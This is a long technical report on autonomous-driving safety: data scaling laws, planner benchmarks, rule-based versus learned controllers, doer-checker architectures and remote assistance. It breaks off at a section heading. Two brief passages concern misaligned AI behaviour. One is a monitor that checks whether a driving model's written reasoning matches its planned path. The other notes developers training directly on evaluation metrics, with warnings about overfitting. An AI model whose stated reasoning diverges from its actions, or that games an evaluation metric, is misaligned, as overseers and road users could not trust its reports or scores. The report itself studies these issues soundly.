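The original estimate of the exponent for data is 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives that estimate more precisely as 0.2849 but disputes the fit behind it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtains about 0.35 on a different text dataset.

The figure more likely comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power. Its formulas have no constant term, so these exponents describe the whole loss. The Chinchilla exponents describe only the part of the loss above a floor of 1.69, which represents the unpredictability of text.

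This difference explains much of the gap. For a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula with the more precise exponent gives a loss of about 2.00, of which about 0.30 depends on the amount of data. Doubling the data cuts that 0.30 by 18% but the total loss by less than 3%. The 18% figure is the relevant one for the Mobileye argument, because the error there is the share of situations not yet learned, which can fall to zero.

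Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data with an exponent of 0.1, and about 14 million times as much with an exponent of 0.28. Even the smaller amount is impractical to collect by brute force. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.1, and about 12 times as much with 0.28.

The correction also removes Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's support for β = 1.25, which is that it reproduces an exponent of 0.1. With β = 2, their formula gives an exponent of 0.25, close to Chinchilla's 0.28. The theory could therefore be roughly right about noise and still greatly underestimate how fast driving models improve.

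### What driving models gain from more data

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested how driving models improve with scale. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving data. The models received the positions of road users, lanes and signals instead of camera images. As computing power increased, their prediction loss fell toward a constant, following a power law.

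The team then let the models drive in 30-second simulations, where a model's errors affect the situations it faces next. Like prediction error, the number of failed scenarios fell as computing power grew, although it levelled off towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures.

A simulation counted as a failure if the model collided or progressed much faster or much slower than the human driver. A model could therefore fail by sensibly waiting where the human went ahead. Some of the constant may reflect this ambiguity, which more training can't remove. The researchers themselves suspect that the constant comes from the limited data, overlapping examples and the simple description of each scene.

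Other studies agree that more data help, but disagree on how performance scales with data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises work by Naumann and colleagues in which scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, and work by Zheng and colleagues that found a power law. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also fits power laws to simulated driving, one for each type of manoeuvre. Reversing was rare and its results were erratic. The model had no reversing collisions after training on 5,000 scenes, but with so few cases this is weak evidence of a low collision rate.

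All these curves show averages over a test set, and an average can fall while the model still fails every time it meets a particular rare situation. The Waymo data came from 5.6 million miles of driving. In other logs, Waymo found one long-tail mile in 3,000. At that rate, the data would include fewer than 2,000 long-tail miles, though the true number may be higher because Waymo filtered the data for interesting driving.

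### Models that reason in words

Even if a situation is missing from a network's driving data, the network may have learned something relevant from other data. Vision-language models train on huge collections of images and text from the web, which include objects rarely seen on roads, such as aeroplanes and sofas. Developers can adapt such a model to output a driving path, which makes it a vision-language-action model. Some of these models first write out their reasoning, for example that a worker is holding a stop sign and the car should therefore wait. Waymo's EMMA and Nvidia's Alpamayo are well-known examples.

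Knowledge learned from web data could help a driving model with new objects and new combinations, but recent tests show that it doesn't reliably affect how the model steers. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards, including hidden pedestrians stepping out and collapsed road surfaces, into photographs of real streets. They gave seven learned planners the original and edited versions of 3,181 scenes, then checked whether each planned path entered the hazardous area.

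The four planners built on language models entered it in 79% to 83% of the edited scenes. The other three entered it in 78% to 92%, and the lowest rate was for ST-P3, a 2022 model with no language component. The edits shifted the planners' paths by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, mostly along the direction of travel, but this was usually not enough to keep them out of it.

These percentages aren't crash rates, because each planner produced one path from a fixed moment, while a real car would replan many times as it approached. The planners also received the same non-visual inputs in both versions. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that web knowledge alone solves the problem of rare hazards.

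Luo and colleagues found that a written reminder about the hazard helped a language model choose a better general strategy, such as slowing or stopping. But choosing to stop is easier than producing a path that stops in time. The written reasoning can also disagree with the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the two while the car is driving. The monitor could catch a model that writes "yield" and then accelerates, but not one whose reasoning and path are both wrong in the same way.

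### Concentrating training on rare cases

If rare examples make up too little of the training data, engineers can raise their share. They can search a fleet's recordings for similar cases, build them in simulation or generate them with another model. Suppose a situation rises from 1 in a million examples to 1 in 10,000. The training needed to learn it falls by a factor of 100 if the requirement grows as 1/p, and by 10,000 if Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right. The study by Zheng and colleagues supports the general idea, since Baniodeh and colleagues report that the study's driving models improved significantly when the data included more long-tail scenarios.

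Training data can emphasize only a limited number of rare situations, because their shares can't exceed 100% in total. Engineers could give 50 situations 1% each and still have half the data for ordinary driving, but they couldn't do this for 100,000 situations, so they have to group them or choose among them.

Generated scenes help when real footage is scarce. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a tool that turns one known failure into many synthetic versions with different lighting, weather, road layouts and obstacle positions, but gives no failure rates before and after training. A generator also needs information about how the rare thing looks and moves. If it draws every fallen motorcyclist in a similar pose, the network may rely on that pose to recognize them.

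World models provide another training signal. These networks predict how a scene will develop, often by generating the next camera images. A recorded path supplies only a few numbers for each moment of driving, while a predicted image can be compared with every part of the real one. *DriveVLA-W0* uses image prediction as extra supervision for a driving model. This may encourage the network to represent a dog or a leash even when neither affected the human driver's path.

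Mobileye's "scenario boosting" changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. If a fallen motorcyclist appears in 1 of 10 million examples and the network fails every time, the failure adds almost nothing to the average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose this objective instead:

min over θ of [ max over s of E(loss on variations of s) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, s is a scenario that someone can describe in words, and E is the average over many variations of that scenario. Mobileye's agent Meteor searches for the scenario with the worst average loss, training reduces the loss on that scenario, and the cycle repeats.

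The idea comes from boosting, an older method that gives extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Boosting works badly with mislabelled data, because a mislabelled image keeps getting extra weight however good the model becomes. Averaging over variations of a scenario avoids this problem, since one bad label has little effect on the average.

Taken literally, the objective doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs. A scenario with a loss of 0.3 that occurs once in 10 billion miles would take priority over one with a loss of 0.2 that occurs every thousand miles. The objective also doesn't account for severity unless the engineers build it into the loss. A developer trying to reduce injuries would need to weight scenarios by both frequency and severity, which are hard to estimate for rare events.

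### Does retraining repair a fault?

Engineers can't open a trained network and change the rule that caused a mistake. Instead, they add training examples and adjust the network's parameters, each of which may affect many kinds of driving. Koopman, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses, reports that adding examples sometimes doesn't fix the mistake. He suspects that end-to-end learning is part of the reason, because finding the data that will correct an unwanted behavior can be laborious, but he calls this speculation.

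Whether retraining helps depends on the type of failure. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes retraining two planners on 50 generated scenes, repeated until they make up about 14% of the training samples. The retraining adjusts the layers that produce the path and switches off the loss terms for detection and mapping. That might teach a planner to brake earlier for a hazard it already represents, but it is unlikely to help one that classifies an armchair as road.

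The same experiment also tests the planners on ordinary recorded scenes, to check that learning the dangerous ones hasn't made normal driving worse. Engineers who add a high-ranking rule to a rulebook also have to recheck old cases, but they can read the rule to work out where it applies. After retraining a network, they can find the changed decisions only by running it again. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that formal verification of such networks is still much less developed than benchmark testing.

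Engineers therefore have to test a repair on variations of the fault that they kept out of the training data. The network would have to handle about 3,000 independent variations without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it now fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. A generator can produce that many overnight, but if it also produced the training scenes, the network may pass by learning patterns peculiar to the generator's scenes, so some of the test cases have to come from real roads.

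## Which kind of controller does better in tests on rare situations?

When a simulator gives the planner the exact position of everything around it, rule-based planners have mostly outscored purely learned ones, even in unusual scenes, and hybrids have scored slightly higher still. The rule-based planners' lead over learned ones is weaker evidence about rare situations than it seems, because the engineers who built the best rule-based planner knew what kinds of scene to expect. Camera-based tests on rare scenes have mostly compared learned controllers with each other.

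### Predicting a driver and driving the car

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and researchers use it to test planners in two ways. In an open-loop test, the recording plays back unchanged, and the planner gets marks for predicting where the human driver went over the next 8 seconds. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car for 15 seconds, so each mistake affects what it has to deal with next. Other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or react to the car using IDM, the car-following model.

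The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. It averages marks for progress, comfort, speed and time to collision, then multiplies the average by penalties. If the planner causes a collision with another vehicle, the scene usually scores zero.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both tests on 1,118 scenes, a set called Val14. The closed-loop scores here are for traffic that reacts:

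| Planner | Kind | Predicting the human path | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |

The two rankings are almost opposites. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives only the centreline of its lane and the car's own recent movement, with no information about other road users. It still predicted human driving better than the other planners in the table. When it drove, its errors accumulated, and in one example it left the road. In the same scene, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and so got a poor prediction score, but it stayed on the road.

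Dauner and colleagues then added a network that adjusts PDM-Closed's path to look more like a human's. When the network adjusted only the part of the path more than 2 seconds ahead, the prediction score doubled to 84. The driving score stayed at 92 because nuPlan's simulated car acts only on the first 2 seconds of each plan. Adjusting the whole path raised the prediction score to 87 but lowered the driving score to 58. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

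### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

PDM-Closed extends IDM in six steps:

1. At the start, it searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centreline.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It builds 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centreline and 1 metre to either side of it.
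4. It simulates 4 seconds of each candidate, including the errors the car will make in following it.
5. It scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.
6. It picks the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within 2 seconds.

These additions raised IDM's driving score from 77 to 92. Removing the crude prediction in step 2 cut the score to 86, the largest drop in the team's tests.

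PDM-Closed also has an advantage it wouldn't have on real roads, because its scoring formula closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade it. It scored 92 in the reactive test, while the recorded human drives scored only 80, partly because the simulated car doesn't follow a recorded path exactly. This gap doesn't show that PDM-Closed, which can't change lanes, drives better than people.

### nuPlan since 2023

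Learned planners have improved since 2023. In *RAD-LAD*, a March 2026 comparison by Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, the best purely learned planner scored 83.3 on Val14, up from 72. PDM-Closed scored 92.1, and a new rule-based planner called RAD scored 92.3. A hybrid that generates paths with a learned model called Diffusion Planner and refines them with rules scored highest, at 92.9.

Differences this small mean little, because the scores also depend on the software that turns a planned path into steering. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced only that software for their own learned planner, LAD, its Val14 score rose from 78.4 to 82.5.

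A harder set, Test14-hard, consists of the 272 scenes in which PDM did worst, according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025). Selecting scenes this way should favour PDM's rivals, but PDM-Closed still scored 75.2 in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, ahead of the best purely learned planner at 70.8. RAD scored 80.5, and the best hybrids scored about 82.

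The simulated traffic probably accounts for some of the rule-based planners' lead. In nuPlan's reactive tests, the surrounding cars follow IDM, the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to build its candidate paths. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with cars driven by a learned model, which it describes as more realistic. Rule-based planners then scored lower, as did a hybrid that relies on rules to correct its paths, while learned planners scored higher.

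### interPlan: ordinary scenes made unusual

The planner PDM-Closed can't change lanes but gets a nearly perfect score on nuPlan, which suggests that the test isn't demanding. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, concluded that nuPlan mostly covers basic driving. They first looked for hard scenes in the existing data by examining the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of these, the simulation was faulty, for example because it placed the car off the road at the start. Another eight contained unrealistic traffic and 13 involved basic mistakes in easy situations, which left only ten candidates.

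The researchers therefore built their own test, interPlan, by editing nuPlan scenes. They added traffic cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars and pedestrians who start to cross as the car approaches, or changed the destination so that the car had to change lanes. They made 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the scene. None of the planners had trained on the edited scenes.

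The table compares PDM-Closed with DTPP, one of the two best learned planners, and with a hybrid that Hallgarten and colleagues built:

| Type of scene | PDM-Closed | DTPP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Accident site | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Squeezing past a parked vehicle | 74 | 10 | 93 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 28 |
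| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 40 | 81 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 36 | 48 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 62 | 34 | 80 |
| **All scenes** | **42** | **25** | **53** |

Hallgarten and colleagues concluded that neither rule-based nor learned planners could drive these scenes safely. PDM-Closed's score of 62 in the lane-change scenes also overstates how well it did. It never reached the lane it needed, and earned its points by driving smoothly and safely in the wrong one.

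In the hybrid, a language model reads a written description of the scene once a second and picks a manoeuvre from a list: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then plans the path for that manoeuvre ten times a second. The hybrid reached the goal lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes but avoided collisions in only 87%, compared with 100% for PDM-Closed. The hybrid also sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck.

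The hybrid's score depended heavily on the language model. It scored 53 with Llama-7B, 48 with the larger Llama-13B and 40 with GPT-3.5, slightly worse than PDM-Closed alone. When the language models generated the path themselves, they scored 16 to 22. A single scene can change the score for its scene type by up to 10 points, so the results for individual types are rough. The overall 11-point gap between the Llama-7B hybrid and PDM-Closed is equivalent to about nine scenes.

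### What RAD added

Ghosh and colleagues later raised the rule-based score on interPlan from 42 to 72 with their planner RAD. Their learned planner, LAD, scored 40, the highest of the learned planners they tested, and a hybrid of the two scored 74. PDM-Closed scored 42 in both papers, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. Some other papers, including *G2DP* (2026), use a 335-scene version of interPlan, so their scores should not be ranked with these.

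RAD keeps PDM-Closed's basic method but searches the map for new paths at every step. It considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and rewards progress towards the destination. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or outside the permitted area. It also considers typical paths extracted from human driving data, but still uses a hand-written formula to choose a path.

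These additions correspond closely to interPlan's scene types. A planner that can use the oncoming lane and relax its rules when blocked has what it needs to pass a parked truck or an accident. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such manoeuvres are general driving skills, and RAD did no worse than PDM-Closed on Val14. But they also checked RAD's design on other interPlan scenes, where it reached 93. RAD's score of 72 shows that engineers can greatly improve a rule-based planner once they know which manoeuvres it lacks, but not how RAD would cope with a kind of scene its designers had never considered.

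Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes labelled "hard" are difficult only because the planner lacks a manoeuvre. Similarly, much of what looked like poor judgement in LAD, a learned planner, was due to missing information. An earlier version received no information about static objects such as barriers and cones. Adding this information raised its Test14-hard score from 59.7 to 68.5, while training it on text about driving added only 1.9 points.

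### Waymo's rare scenes

Planners in nuPlan and interPlan receive a list of objects and their positions. In Waymo's WOD-E2E, the controller receives camera images and must also identify what they show. Xu and colleagues compiled its 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, from situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. They give the total as about 12 hours, but segments of that number and length would total about 22 hours.

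The set has eleven categories. Nine cover construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, objects on the road, special vehicles such as ambulances, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, and manoeuvres on multi-lane roads. The other two are "Spotlight", for which Waymo searched for unusual objects using Gemini, a model from its sister company Google, and "Others".

The test is open-loop, but the controller doesn't have to copy the recorded driver. Human raters find the moment when the critical event becomes visible and choose three possible paths for the next 5 seconds. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three must be acceptable.

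The controller plans its own path from the same moment. At 3 and 5 seconds, the test compares its position with the rated paths:

score = rating × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here e is the larger of two ratios: the sideways error divided by the permitted sideways error, and the lengthwise error divided by the permitted lengthwise error. The permitted errors are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. They are smaller at low speeds. The controller gets its best score against any of the three paths, averaged over the two times, and an average below 4 is raised to 4. Suppose the controller follows a path rated 10 but is 1.5 metres to one side of it at 3 seconds, with no other rated path nearby. It scores 3.2 at 3 seconds and, if it is back on the path at 5 seconds, 6.6 overall.

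This scoring method accepts more than one good answer, which matters when a driver could reasonably either wait or go round. But at higher speeds, a controller can plan to stop 4 metres beyond the raters' stopping point and still get full marks, even if a pedestrian is standing in those 4 metres. A sensible path can also get the minimum score if it resembles none of the three rated ones.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published score among the results here, 8.135. Seo and Joa trained a small add-on for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 that controls how strongly the model's written reasoning influences the path. A month later, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110 for a planner that has no language model and looks again at the parts of the image that each candidate path would cross. A planner can therefore score near the top without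 written reasoning.

Progress has been slow by this measure. Poutine, the best of the early entries that Xu and colleagues describe, scored 7.986, and about a year of work added 0.15 points. Unusual objects remain harder than average. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.060 overall for one model but 7.251 on Spotlight.

Some developers also train their systems directly on the metric used to evaluate them. Poutine's developers used the rater score as a reward, and Sun and colleagues trained their planner to predict that score when choosing between paths. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that reward-based training can overfit to a metric's thresholds, and that raters' preferences depend on their instructions and on how the scene is framed.

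All the entries that Xu and colleagues describe are learned controllers, so the test can't show whether a rule-based planner using ordinary perception software would do better or worse on the same scenes.

### End-to-end models in closed loop

Testing an end-to-end model in closed loop is harder, because the simulator has to generate new camera images whenever the car leaves the recorded path. AlpaSim does this with three-dimensional reconstructions of real drives. Seo and Joa ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 300 reconstructed scenes for 10 seconds each and counted a pass if the car stayed on the road and caused no front or side collision:

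| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning removed | 243 | 21 |
| Unmodified | 252 | 13 |
| Influence of reasoning adjusted | 262 | 7 |

Reasoning helped the model here, and adjusting the reasoning's influence helped more. Each version drove each scene only once, so chance may account for part of the differences. Even the best version failed in 38 scenes, about one in eight. Seo and Joa don't describe the scenes as rare.

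Sun and colleagues also tested GGDriver in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where it got a driving score of 72.18. That score and GGDriver's 8.110 on WOD-E2E come from different scenes and formulas, so comparing them doesn't show how much accumulating errors would worsen its driving in Waymo's rare situations.

Newer tests of rare situations may still be open-loop. In *nuReasoning* (2026), other road users replay their recorded paths. The planner loses marks if it is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area, but half of the remaining marks are for resembling the human driver. The recorded driver is a useful guide in an odd situation, but Dauner and colleagues found that planners that closely matched recorded human driving could still drive poorly.

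### What the tests leave out

nuPlan and interPlan give planners exact positions, which removes one of the most common causes of failure in rare situations. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software lost the woman's past movement whenever it reclassified her. nuPlan would have given the planner her position, speed and direction at every step, and PDM-Closed's assumption that she would keep walking would probably have been enough. A rule-based planner's score of 92 therefore applies only to the part of the system that comes after perception.

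Open-loop tests don't measure how errors accumulate. WOD-E2E grades a single 5-second plan from a position that a real vehicle reached by driving well. A learned controller that drifts might never have reached that position, so the test can overrate it. The test can also penalize a controller for a poor first plan that a real car could correct.

All these tests also rely on a list of situations that someone drew up, and any such list leaves some out. Hallgarten and colleagues chose eight types of scene, and Waymo's engineers wrote search criteria for their categories. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds an 80-scene "long-tail" version of interPlan by applying eight templates to ten base scenes, so it tests whether a planner handles variations of known difficulties.

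Because of this selection, a test score also doesn't measure coverage. interPlan has ten scenes of each type, and WOD-E2E gives its eleven category scores equal weight, regardless of how often each category occurs or how dangerous it is. Engineers can't apply the Good-Turing method to these collections either, because it requires a record of ordinary driving.

### Which failures the comparison covers

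The clearest results concern vehicles that interpret a scene correctly but lack a suitable manoeuvre. PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites because it stopped behind the crashed cars and couldn't go round them. RAD, which can change lanes and relax its rules, raised the rule-based score on interPlan by 30 points. LAD scored 32 points lower than RAD, even though it was trained on a million scenes of human driving that included lane changes. For this kind of failure, adding the missing manoeuvre by hand has worked better than relying on a network to learn it, provided that an engineer knows it is missing.

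The evidence is much weaker for misinterpretation. At an accident site, a planner has to infer that the crashed cars won't move off, a task that seems suited to a language model. The Llama-7B hybrid scored 20 there and PDM-Closed scored zero, but the difference amounts to only two of the ten scenes, and the GPT-3.5 version also scored zero. Adding LAD to RAD raised the interPlan score by 2 points, equivalent to less than two scenes out of 80. A learned component may well help a rule-based planner interpret unusual scenes, but these tests are too small to establish by how much.

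These tests do not directly compare how the two kinds of controller handle failures of perception. A fair comparison would run a rule-based planner on the output of real perception software and an end-to-end model on the same camera images, both in closed loop, using scenes that neither team helped choose.

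## How do deployed vehicles combine rules, learning and human help?

Benchmarks score one planner at a time, but companies that run driverless vehicles usually add other safeguards. Waymo has a learned model propose each path and a separate layer check it. Mobileye divides the work among trained and hand-written components. When the onboard software has low confidence, the vehicle can also send a query to a person working remotely. Remote staff can answer only so many queries, and Waymo's cars exceeded that limit during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

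### Learned planners and what surrounds them

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large trained model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part merges camera, lidar and radar data into a representation of objects and other features. The slow part is a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the slow part can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

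The parts exchange learned numerical features, so engineers can train the whole chain at once, as with an end-to-end model. But the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which make its paths easier to check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. One reason for this caution is that even the best AI models still hallucinate, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Neither of Waymo's own posts gives the share of paths that the layer rejects, so outsiders can't tell how much safety it adds.

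Mobileye builds what Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call a compound system. Trained components describe the scene, and other components, some of them formulas such as RSS, decide what to do. They argue that each component then needs far less training data than a single end-to-end network, though the description may omit things.

Mobileye is also adding a slow layer, according to *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026). The fast layer steers and brakes dozens of times a second. When a police officer blocks a lane, the fast layer only avoids hitting the officer, while the slow layer should recognise that the officer is giving an order. The slow layer changes the planner's priorities instead of steering, for example by making the planner yield more readily or stop overtaking.

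Tesla and the British company Wayve rely on end-to-end models, but written rules can still affect such a model through its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who work for a Tesla competitor, cite Elon Musk's account that Tesla had to remove recordings of drivers rolling slowly through stop signs so that its network wouldn't copy the habit. The two researchers also suspected in 2024 that Tesla's network has a second output that describes the surroundings, because the car displays such a description to the driver. Training on this output would help with rare objects, since a car passes many more tractors parked beside the road than tractors directly in its way.

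Nvidia runs a learned planner beside a conventional one, so the vehicle has a second source of paths if the learned planner's path is unsafe.

### How a checker works

Engineers call the general pattern "doer-checker". When the checker can hand over to a second controller, they call it a simplex architecture. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes three parts: an advanced controller, which may be a black box, a simpler baseline controller that emphasises safety, and a decision module that switches between them. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) also allows a second baseline controller behind the first, for when conditions are too bad for either of the others. A typical cycle goes like this:

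1. The advanced controller proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker works out where other road users could be during that time.
3. It tests whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path obeys traffic rules, and whether it stays clear of everyone else.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it.
5. If the path fails, the car follows the baseline controller's path instead, for example by braking in its lane.

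Engineers then need to verify the checker and the baseline controller, which can be short enough for a mathematical proof, but not the network that proposed the path.

The last step works only if the car still has a safe alternative when the checker rejects a path. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) therefore requires every component that proposes a path to supply a fail-safe path with it. The checker tests whether the fail-safe path avoids anywhere other road users could reach under worst-case assumptions. If the next proposal fails, the car can use a fail-safe path that has already passed.

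*Mosaic* (2026) combines the rule-based PDM-Closed with a learned planner and uses a milder test. Its verifier assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, and rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds. If it rejects one planner's path, it tries the other's. Because one verifier does all the checking, engineers can see which planner's path it rejected and why.

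Two seconds is a short warning at higher speeds. Both planners originally used an emergency braking rate of 4.05 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/8.1 metres to stop, and it covers 2v metres in two seconds. The two distances are equal at 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h. Above that speed, a car braking at this rate would hit a stationary object if it started only when the test failed. A longer or more pessimistic test would give more warning, but it would also reject more harmless paths.

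Waymo's checking layer differs from the textbook pattern because it is itself "AI-based". Training may help the layer judge situations that no formula covers, but it also makes the layer harder to verify, which reduces the pattern's appeal.

### When the planner and the checker make the same mistake

*The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that in the simplest designs, the checker uses the planner's model of the surroundings. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path through them, and the checker will approve it because the road appears empty. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept discarding the woman's past movement. A checker that relied on the same predictions would have approved the plan until it was too late.

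A checker is much less effective if it shares some of the planner's perception errors. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million hours. But suppose 20% of the dangerous paths result from perception errors that the checker shares. All of those get through, along with 1% of the rest, so the car follows a dangerous path about once in 48,000 hours. Improving the checker's rules would barely change this figure.

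Engineers can give the checker its own sensors and perception software, but this second system can report an object that isn't there, and the car may then brake hard for no reason. *The Safety Shell* warns that such false alarms can make the vehicle less safe overall. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but according to its 2025 description, the decoder that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them. The layer may therefore share some of the planner's mistakes.

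A checker can also approve a path that is safe from collisions but wrong for other reasons. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing checks focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. If police have closed a street for a foot race but it is empty for the moment, a path into it would pass all three checks.

### Keeping the vehicle out of difficult conditions

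Operators have three fallbacks for situations the onboard software can't handle. In Ashby's terms, narrowing the ODD removes disturbances, accepting a safe stop adds acceptable outcomes, and remote assistance adds responses.

An operator can narrow the ODD by keeping cars inside an area it has mapped and tested, recalling them before a storm, or keeping them off freeways. Waymo uses its detailed maps as a kind of memory, so the onboard computer can devote its processing to what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The sensors still have to detect these changes because the map can go out of date.

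Restrictions work best when the operator knows about the problem before the car sets out. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers send companies "avoid the area" messages about fires and other incidents, but a car may already be there when the message arrives. Recalling a whole fleet takes longer, and the cars may have to drive through the affected area to leave it.

### When stopping is the hazard

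A vehicle that can't continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff, and several of the others described similar behaviour.

For this manoeuvre, the car needs somewhere to pull over and enough understanding of the scene to get there. Without these, it may stop in a traffic lane, where another vehicle could hit it. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

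Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to get there.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for what counts. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he applies this to cars waiting for remote help. If the car keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, it is a Level 4 vehicle. If it simply pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

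A car that stops with its hazard lights on may protect its passengers but can still endanger other people, for example by blocking an ambulance.

### What remote assistance needs to work

A Waymo car sends a question, and the system assigns it to a human agent with the right training. The agent might confirm what a signal means or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car then decides whether to follow the advice. Motional's cars propose a plan that the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes that take the car around a crowded pick-up area.

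Koopman gives four conditions for this to be safe:

1. The vehicle knows when to ask.
2. The person understands the scene.
3. The person has the time and the authority to resolve the problem.
4. The person seldom makes mistakes, because the vehicle may be unable to correct them.

Remote staff can't help a car that misreads a scene with high confidence, because it doesn't request help. When a car does request help, the live camera view may not show enough. Koopman gives the example of a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. He estimates that a person could need tens of seconds or more to understand a complex scene, whereas Waymo says its average response takes "a matter of seconds". Both may be right, since many of Waymo's requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

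*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, focuses more on latency, the delay in sending data between the car and the agent. Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the time a person needs to study a scene. They matter more for remote driving, because a car moving at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, which allows remote driving, gave Markey no latency figure.

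All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote agents. But his office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because its own system couldn't determine the answer. Koopman gives the example of whether a traffic light is red.

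### How many people assist how many cars?

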